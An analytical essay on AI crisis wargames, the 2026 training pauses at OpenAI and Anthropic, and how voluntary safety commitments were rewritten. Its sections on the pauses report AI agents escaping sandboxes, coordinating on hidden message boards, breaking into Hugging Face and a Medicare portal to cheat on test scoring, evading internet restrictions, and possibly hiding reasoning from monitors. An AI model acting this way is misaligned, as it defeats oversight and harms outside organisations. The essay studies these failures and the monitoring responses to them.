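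A single company can still measure whether it has fixed a particular fault. Suppose an exercise reveals that the emergency contact list is out of date, and deputies answer 11 of 20 surprise calls (55%) before the company corrects the list and 18 of 20 (90%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from about 10 to 60 percentage points, but it excludes zero. This would show that deputies had become easier to reach, though not that the exercise had made the company better at handling emergencies in general. None of the AI exercises above has demonstrated even a specific improvement of this kind.

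The value of an exercise depends heavily on what the organisers do afterwards. *Midway to Milliseconds*, by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that wargames help only if they are frequent, well designed and acted on by the armed forces, and that American practice fails on all three counts. This is opinion, but governments have neglected the lessons of past exercises, including some on pandemics.

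A US Army exercise offers a more encouraging example. Breaking Defense reports that 14 technology executives suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict. The Army then planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units, using money it had set aside beforehand. The tests could show whether the tools work. An AI developer could similarly reserve engineers' time for repairs before it holds an exercise.

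### How the design shapes the result

Some findings reflect assumptions that the designers built into the exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Governments fell behind in most games, which shows that the players did not overcome this built-in difficulty but is only weak evidence that real governments face one as large. Players of Robot Insurgency found attribution crucial, but the scenario withheld the attacker's identity for the first half. RAND's notetakers were also looking for playbooks that the players might need, so the finding that they needed several is unsurprising.

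Intelligence Rising's designers also chose to make AI advance faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to realise that progress might be faster than expected. They candidly reported that, to their surprise, the faster pace proved more accurate than their estimates, so the game's best prediction was one they did not believe when they made it.

Small rules can have large effects too. In the CSIS game, a side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In an invented version with ten targets and 30 tokens per side, a defender who spreads tokens evenly puts three on each target. The attacker then needs six tokens to win a target, so 30 tokens win five. If a lead of one token were enough, the attacker would need only four per target and could win seven. The rule change alone would raise the defender's losses by 40%. The US Army War College's journal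 War Room (2026) warns that teaching games with strict rules can become detached from reality in this way, and that players may concentrate on the rules. Looser games avoid this but depend more on the facilitator's judgement, which is harder for others to inspect.

Compressed time may exaggerate some of the failures. If a 30-minute round represents three months, events move more than 4,000 times as fast as in real life. Real governments could use those three months to commission tests, consult lawyers and talk to each other, so they might reach an agreement that players could not reach in half an hour. RAND's exercises have less of this problem, since a real committee might well have to advise the president after an hour's meeting.

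The players in Robot Insurgency also differed from the people they represented. Of the 50 participants in its four runs, only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those officials took part in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of whom were junior. Analysts may know more about AI than a secretary of defence would, but they have less experience of meetings where everyone is defending their own department's interests.

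Intelligence Rising attracted people who were already interested in AI risk, and five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, where that interest is especially strong. This bias makes the finding that players never delayed deployment more convincing, because a group less worried about AI would be unlikely to have done better under the same rules.

However, the lack of real stakes could bias the result in either direction. A player who deploys an unsafe system causes no real deaths, and a player who waits may lose the game. A real executive would have much more to lose from a catastrophe, but would also risk far more money and status by delaying. OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra in August 2026 shows that developers do sometimes hold back, though Astra was far less powerful than the technology at the end of the game.

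The 43 games give only limited evidence of how rarely teams would delay. Suppose one team in each game could have delayed and none did. If the games were independent, the true rate of delay could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. But three facilitators ran all the games and exchanged lessons, so games under the same facilitator probably resembled each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between those games, the 43 would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 15%. That is still low, but it applies only to players like these under these rules. More games would narrow the range but wouldn't make the result more applicable to a real boardroom.

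The records are also thin. The three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper about it, filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied largely on memory and some reports to clients. They disclose all this and say that exercises by other teams would be a useful check.

Outsiders can examine even less of RAND's work. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but the three American after-action reports described above cover only 20 runs. If "hundreds" means at least 200, those reports cover at most a tenth. The unpublished runs may have had similar results, and senior officials might refuse to play if they expected an account to be published. But nobody outside RAND can tell whether it published the typical runs or the most interesting ones.

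### What an exercise can find without forecasting

Defenders of exercises reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that the exercises aren't meant to predict anything. Smith and colleagues use games because nobody yet knows which factors in an AI crisis will matter or how they are connected. Girven describes the RAND series as a source of feedback in a field that is still largely speculative, and as practice for a discipline that people need before the crisis comes. *Rehearsing the Future*, an online essay in favour of tabletop exercises, also emphasises practice in making judgements under time pressure.

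The reply is strongest when an exercise is used to find faults in a plan, because a fault needs to appear only once. If a contradiction has a 30% chance of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, it has a 76% chance of appearing at least once in four runs and a 97% chance in ten. Anyone can then confirm it by reading the plan, even if the players were students and the scenario was far-fetched. An exercise used to forecast how often something will happen, by contrast, needs players and rules that resemble reality.

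But this defence covers only part of what organisers publish. It works for the CISA exercise that tested a draft playbook, but not for claims about how people would behave, such as that China would be more cautious than the United States or that the side in second place would probably attack the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their games made them more worried about military conflict over AI. They may be right to worry, but games that they designed and refereed should not have increased their worry much. When an exercise has no written plan, there is also no text in which anyone could check a fault. Such exercises can show that officials want a back channel to China or a list of systems to shut down first. These are sensible suggestions, but somebody still has to build them and find out whether they work.

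RAND has proposed later runs of Robot Insurgency in which players could identify the attacker quickly or receive a ready-made playbook to criticise. RAND could then compare these groups with the earlier ones, although randomly assigning new groups to each version would be better. If players who can identify the attacker still argue for an hour, attribution was not the main obstacle.

A government could run the same comparison with a one-page protocol for the first day after a capability jump. Half the groups would receive the page, and observers would time how long each group took to preserve the evidence, question the developer and name someone to decide on further steps. The exercise would also need a scenario in which the page's instructions are wrong, for example because the developer's contact person is the source of the leak. Huang may be right that nobody can write a manual for every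 threat, but a page for the first day is a smaller task, and a few afternoons of exercises would be enough to find its worst mistakes.

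## How AI companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026. These pauses are better evidence about response protocols than any exercise, because the companies lost time and money by stopping. One pause began when OpenAI concluded in August that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the kind of finding that frontier safety policies are written for. Most of the others followed misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Agents had entered computer systems without authorisation. Published policies gave less guidance on such misbehaviour, so the companies had to improvise more.

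### Astra and the Critical threshold

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

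OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. About a day passed between the conclusion and the announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

The formal designation came 25 days later, on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. Experts also found that Astra could build working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

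OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release on the same day it confirmed the danger. Customers began to receive Astra two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

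These are large improvements, but the framework gives no figure to compare them with. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. If each jailbreak has an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 20 has an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's filters and account checks should stop some of those attacks, but the framework doesn't specify how many they must stop.

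Another safeguard depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported on 4 September that Astra appeared to write out less of its reasoning, which could make this monitoring less reliable. Although the rule had made OpenAI act on incomplete evidence of danger, the company could still decide how much evidence of safety was enough.

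### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release. It ran the tests in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. The agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

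Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Response | Days before OpenAI stopped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board | About 55 |
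| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue | 23 |
| 5 July | Signs that an intruder had taken control of a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigated and stopped the tests on 20 July | 1 |

On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the staff identified the right test, but they let it run. Their decision was understandable, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A rule that agents must stay within their assigned systems would have made it easier to stop the test then, 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Stopping would also have done little harm. If the attack was 500 times as harmful as a needless interruption, the formula for false alarms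 would justify stopping at a 0.2% probability of an attack.

The condition for the restart on 7 July was too narrow. Staff had blocked the known route to administrator access and removed exposed credentials, so the fault that caused the outage seemed to be under control. But those in charge did not know that agents had been cooperating through the service for weeks. Some of the agents in the new tests came from a model that had trained during that period. On 8 July, they reached the internet again and built a new message board. If the restart had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repair, the investigators might have found the team that had noticed the first board in May.

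Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, the day after the alert, OpenAI's investigators linked the attack to their own agents, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It responded quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then nine days had passed since the attack began.

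Containing the models took longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. A developer can only stop the copies it knows about, so it should have an up-to-date list of them before an emergency.

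### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The public learned of this pause on 18 August, at most 29 days after it began, assuming it began no earlier than 20 July. OpenAI did not give the pause's exact dates. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, or at most 39 days on the same assumption.

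OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework covered Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond it. The company's published rules do not appear to have specified a two-week pause. OpenAI also set new standards for the larger runs while it was holding them back. This let it use what it had just learned, but it meant that people waiting to resume helped decide what would count as safe.

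The standards included stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed the July attack. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This shows that OpenAI could have caught that attack, but it is weaker evidence that the system would catch future ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that researchers had used hindsight from the investigation to help the monitor recognise such behaviour.

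OpenAI's tests of Astra also applied only partly to the run that restarted on 28 August. The larger runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of the model. More training can change how a model behaves, so the company needed evidence from those versions too. It had planned to get some of this evidence from smaller training runs before starting the large one, but when it announced the restart, it mentioned only that new safety and security requirements were in place.

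No outside group appears to have checked whether those requirements were sufficient. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR agreed to a scope that excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The large run resumed two days after METR published its report. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's countermeasures would address the causes of an incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A two-week pause leaves little time for that unless access to the company's records has been arranged in advance.

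### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). BusinessToday reports that, in what appears to be the same incident, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came 11 days after they regained internet access.

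This incident is more convincing evidence for the new monitoring than the replay, because nobody had tuned the monitoring to it beforehand. It is less reassuring about the isolation measures, because an agent found a fault in them even after OpenAI had strengthened them before restarting. The monitoring gave the company time to respond before the failure became another attack.

By 25 September, OpenAI had also decided to pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connects this decision with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either explanation would make misbehaviour the cause, but no published rule shows whether a single escape from a training environment was enough to trigger the pause or the company was reacting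 to a series of incidents.

OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a weak restart condition because it includes no specific test and no designated approver. By 18 November, OpenAI described frontier training without live internet access as part of its normal process, and it has since developed GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the paused work has therefore almost certainly resumed, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the pause ended or what evidence justified ending it.

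OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Finding the problem in a pre-release test does much less harm than learning about it from an attack. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, which is another reason for approvals to expire.

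### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

A company can stop a model without telling the people the model has already affected. OpenAI learned in August of unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline like New York's, and would have met a 15-day deadline like California's only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

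OpenAI had told Hugging Face that its agents were involved on the same day it realised this. The two companies were already comparing evidence, so OpenAI knew whom to contact. The Australian case suggests that a protocol should assign someone to notify each affected organisation within a set time after staff discover the access.

### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days later, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. The earliest incident it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's response suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Still, Anthropic reacted quickly to its competitor's announcement. Other developers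 could formally commit to searching their own records whenever a rival has a serious incident.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator's environment had an unintended internet connection. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

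In response, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal hacking tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models learn, for several weeks. It announced these pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, 32 days after disclosing the three incidents. By then, both kinds of hacking test and most of the training had resumed. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training.

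No published commitment appears to have required these halts. Anthropic had dropped its broader pledge to pause in February, and its remaining promise to delay applied to automated research. Its restart measures were fairly specific. It built a classifier, an automated filter that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. The monitors found configuration errors that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems.

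External testers had to agree to new practices before they could resume. By default, they must cut off internet access and confirm that it is off before each test. They must also state the permitted targets, monitor the model continuously and let it try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Anthropic also asks them to check that each task has a solution, and the July attack shows why this matters. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

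An experiment also supported pausing selected training environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that removing faulty tasks reduces the danger, although Anthropic does not believe these tasks are the only cause.

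Anthropic had taken similar precautions earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and reinstated those only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

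These are clear restart conditions, but they did not cover the places where the July incidents occurred. Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had let their hacking test continue on 27 June. Anthropic later added that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits now include a deliberately faulty hacking task with no permitted solution, to test whether a model will look for a forbidden one.

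### Rules written after the pauses

The delays below use the first relevant sign that each company had, or the earliest incident if it had noticed nothing.

| Pause | Cause | Delay before action | Delay before public notice of the pause | Length | Published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra, August | Capability finding | About a day after the conclusion | At most a day | Varied by job | Yes |
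| OpenAI's hacking tests, July | Misbehaviour | About 55 days | 1 day | The main test was still off in late August | None apparent |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Misbehaviour and capability | Start date not public | At most 29 days | Two weeks; largest run at most 39 days | In part, for Astra |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Misbehaviour | At most 5 days after the escape | At most 5 days | No announced end | None apparent |
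| Anthropic's hacking tests and risky training | Misbehaviour | About three months or more | At most 39 days | Several weeks for training | None apparent |

OpenAI's August pause was the fastest, and the only one that clearly followed a published rule. One case isn't enough to show that the rule made the pause faster, and the attack had made OpenAI unusually alert. But its staff had a named threshold to apply to the Astra results, while the people who saw the warnings in May and June had no comparable threshold.

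In its August report, OpenAI described plans for a new response protocol. It planned to classify warning signs, including attempts to get around security controls and unauthorised cooperation between agents, by severity. The protocol would name the teams that must respond and state who may stop work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. OpenAI was also building software to end a test if the staff it paged did not respond.

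By November, OpenAI had made at least one stop automatic. Its system halts a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The trigger is well chosen because such training should have no internet connection at all, which leaves little to debate. In an escape like the one in September, it would have stopped the job without waiting for a human decision. It would not, by itself, stop agents from cooperating over an internal service, as they did before they reached the internet in May, so OpenAI still needs people who can recognise that behaviour and have the authority to act.

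The Preparedness Framework has changed more slowly. OpenAI promised on 18 August to extend it across training and deployment, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October OpenAI revised a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In November, OpenAI said it had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders have to combine the 2025 framework with several announcements from 2026 to work out what would now stop a training run at OpenAI, and the company has not said which announcements it considers binding.

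## Why companies rewrite commitments that become costly

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment at any time, even one it considers binding, and the temptation is greatest when the commitment starts to constrain it. A promise to pause earns goodwill and requires almost no sacrifice while no model is near the threshold. The company has to give up more later, when a model is nearly ready but the safeguards are not.

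In an invented example, a pause costs a company $50 million a month, and openly breaking its promise to pause would cost $200 million in lost trust. The company will keep the promise if the pause would last less than four months, and break it if the pause would last a year. It could also rewrite the promise beforehand, which would cost only $60 million because the company has not been caught breaking a promise. If there is a 10% chance that a year-long pause will become necessary, the company will leave the promise alone, at an average cost of $20 million (10% of $200 million). Rewriting becomes cheaper once that chance passes 30%.

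Companies are therefore likely to weaken their commitments as the thresholds approach, before they have broken any. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Outsiders usually can't tell this weakening from a change based on what a company has honestly learned.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying new models whenever it could scale up faster than it could follow its own safety procedures. It also said it would not lower a model's safety level because other companies' language models were just as dangerous. It might loosen its restrictions substantially only in an emergency where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Anthropic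 also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the current policy no longer includes that promise.

| Date | Version | Change to the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause or delay whenever safeguards lag; define the fourth safety level before first training a model at the third |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Pledge kept, with more room to judge which tests and safeguards are adequate |
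| March 2025 | 2.1 | Promise to define the next level in advance dropped |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Unconditional pledge dropped; some commitments now depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

The 2024 revision kept the pledge but made it depend more on judgement. Anthropic replaced the list of specific controls required at its third safety level, ASL-3, with a description of the results those controls had to achieve. It also stopped using fixed tests, as described earlier. These changes let the company adopt better methods as it found them. They also meant that Anthropic could follow the pledge's exact wording while having more say over when the pledge applied.

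Anthropic made two of the later changes just before the old commitments would have applied. At the end of March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, and later that month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It justified the second change by arguing that the main danger at that level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but a company that couldn't meet the old standard in time would also have had a strong incentive to accept it.

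Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule out its automated-research threshold. That report probably didn't cause the rewrite, because a comprehensive rewrite takes longer than two weeks. However, the thresholds were getting closer, and Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

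### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

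Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that a company acting alone may be unable to build the safeguards needed at the higher levels. RAND had said that the strongest level of security for model weights, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models became that dangerous, but politics moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

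The evidence was also less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but they were too easy for passing to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade its rivals to stop.

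Anthropic found that listing the controls for future models in advance was too rigid. It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about its risks. It could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

The argument about impossible safeguards is weaker than it looks, because the 2023 pledge already required Anthropic to pause if it could not build a safeguard, and to stay paused until it could. Anthropic later changed its view of whether such a pause was worthwhile. The argument about a lone pause is better, but it depends on the pause's length. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra in September, so a careful developer can evidently survive a short pause. Nobody has tested a pause of a year or more, which the strongest security might require.

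### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on what other companies do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
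| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

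Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the situation Anthropic says it fears, and the one in which a pause would be most valuable if others joined. Its promise to delay when it leads is also limited, because a delay uses up the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs eight months to make its models safe, the promise will expire about halfway through.

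The promise about careful competitors is hard to trigger because a single exception cancels it. If each of five competitors has an independent 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all five can is 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one.

OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, but it works in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it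 appeared.

The two policies differ in an important way when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so until then it is free to continue. OpenAI's clause also depends on a release, which anyone can observe, whereas Anthropic has to judge what its competitors will soon develop. But OpenAI decides for itself whether an adjustment adds meaningful risk, and a company under pressure will usually decide that it does not.

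OpenAI's clause probably still stands. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the new version will keep the four conditions.

### Critics and defenders of the change

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, for example, cannot get those years back. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

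Other critics, such as the LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier, doubt that Anthropic ever made a firm promise, and the 2023 policy gives this view some support. If a model set off a warning, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If the company decided that the test had been too conservative, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. If the danger was real, it had to define the next safety level and put the containment measures in place before resuming. In both cases, Anthropic wrote the standard for ending the pause.

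Defenders can reply that Anthropic never hid this, because the 2023 policy included the procedure for changing it, which required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky makes a similar point in his reply about escape clauses. Anthropic credits the old policy with stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Version 3.0 also added duties, including regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review.

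However, in the same 2023 procedure, Anthropic said to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. Dropping the pledge went far beyond that. Anthropic also did not use the emergency exception it had written for itself, since by its own account the dangerous situation had not arisen. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about reliance. Anthropic deserves credit for withdrawing the promise openly instead of quietly failing to keep it, but doing so still makes its next promise less valuable.

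In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company has that freedom without a policy, so the statement adds no commitment. But it does stop managers from arguing that the policy forbids a pause unless its conditions about rivals are met.

Anthropic has since used the freedom. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic might extend it, and that the company had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement. Its shares were up more than 8% that day, so investors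 did not obviously punish the delay.

This is good evidence that a company can be cautious without a rule, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if it were losing, because Anthropic chose the date and length of the delay.

A retroactive if-then commitment might suit ambiguous evidence better than the old pledge did. The company could continue while the tests were inconclusive. If a later study showed that the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would have to add the missing safeguards or withdraw both that model and any stronger successors. The long laboratory trial would still have consequences, even if newer models had replaced the one it tested. But some of the harm could happen before the commitment applied, and withdrawing a model cannot recall stolen weights. Customers would also depend on the successors by then, so the company would be under even more pressure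 to rewrite the commitment.

### When two companies can pause together

Whether a conditional pause can last depends on what each company gains by continuing alone. The table below shows invented payoffs, with company A's first in each cell and company B's second.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause, because each avoids a catastrophe without falling behind the other. If A is certain that B will pause, A gets a payoff of 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it pauses. The same is true for B, so the joint pause is stable. But if A is certain that B will continue, it gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it continues. It is therefore also stable for both companies to continue, even though each would prefer the joint pause.

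Doubt decides between the two outcomes. Let *q* be the probability that A gives to B's pausing. Pausing is worth 4*q* to A, and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). A should pause only if

*q* > 2/3

If A is 80% confident that B will pause, pausing is worth 3.2 to A and continuing is worth 2.8. At 60% confidence, pausing is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.6, so A continues. B sees A's doubts and becomes less sure that A will pause, and the pause can collapse even though neither company wanted to cheat.

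More competitors make this worse. Suppose a single company that continues is enough to spoil the pause, and A has four rivals that are each 90% likely to pause. The chance that all four will pause is only 66%, just short of the two thirds A needs. This helps explain why Anthropic's promise about careful competitors would so rarely apply.

If winning the race alone is worth more than a joint pause, a company has reason to continue even when it is confident that its rival will pause. Suppose a company that continues while its rival pauses gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Each company then does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, so a simple promise to pause is worthless even if both companies fully trust each other.

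Quick detection can keep the pause viable in that case. If the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and a company resumes training as soon as it discovers that its rival is still training, it loses out from pausing alone only until that discovery.

| Time to discover that the rival is continuing | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
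| Not within the year | 67% | No confidence is enough |
| 6 months | 40% | 67% |
| 1 month | 8% | 9% |

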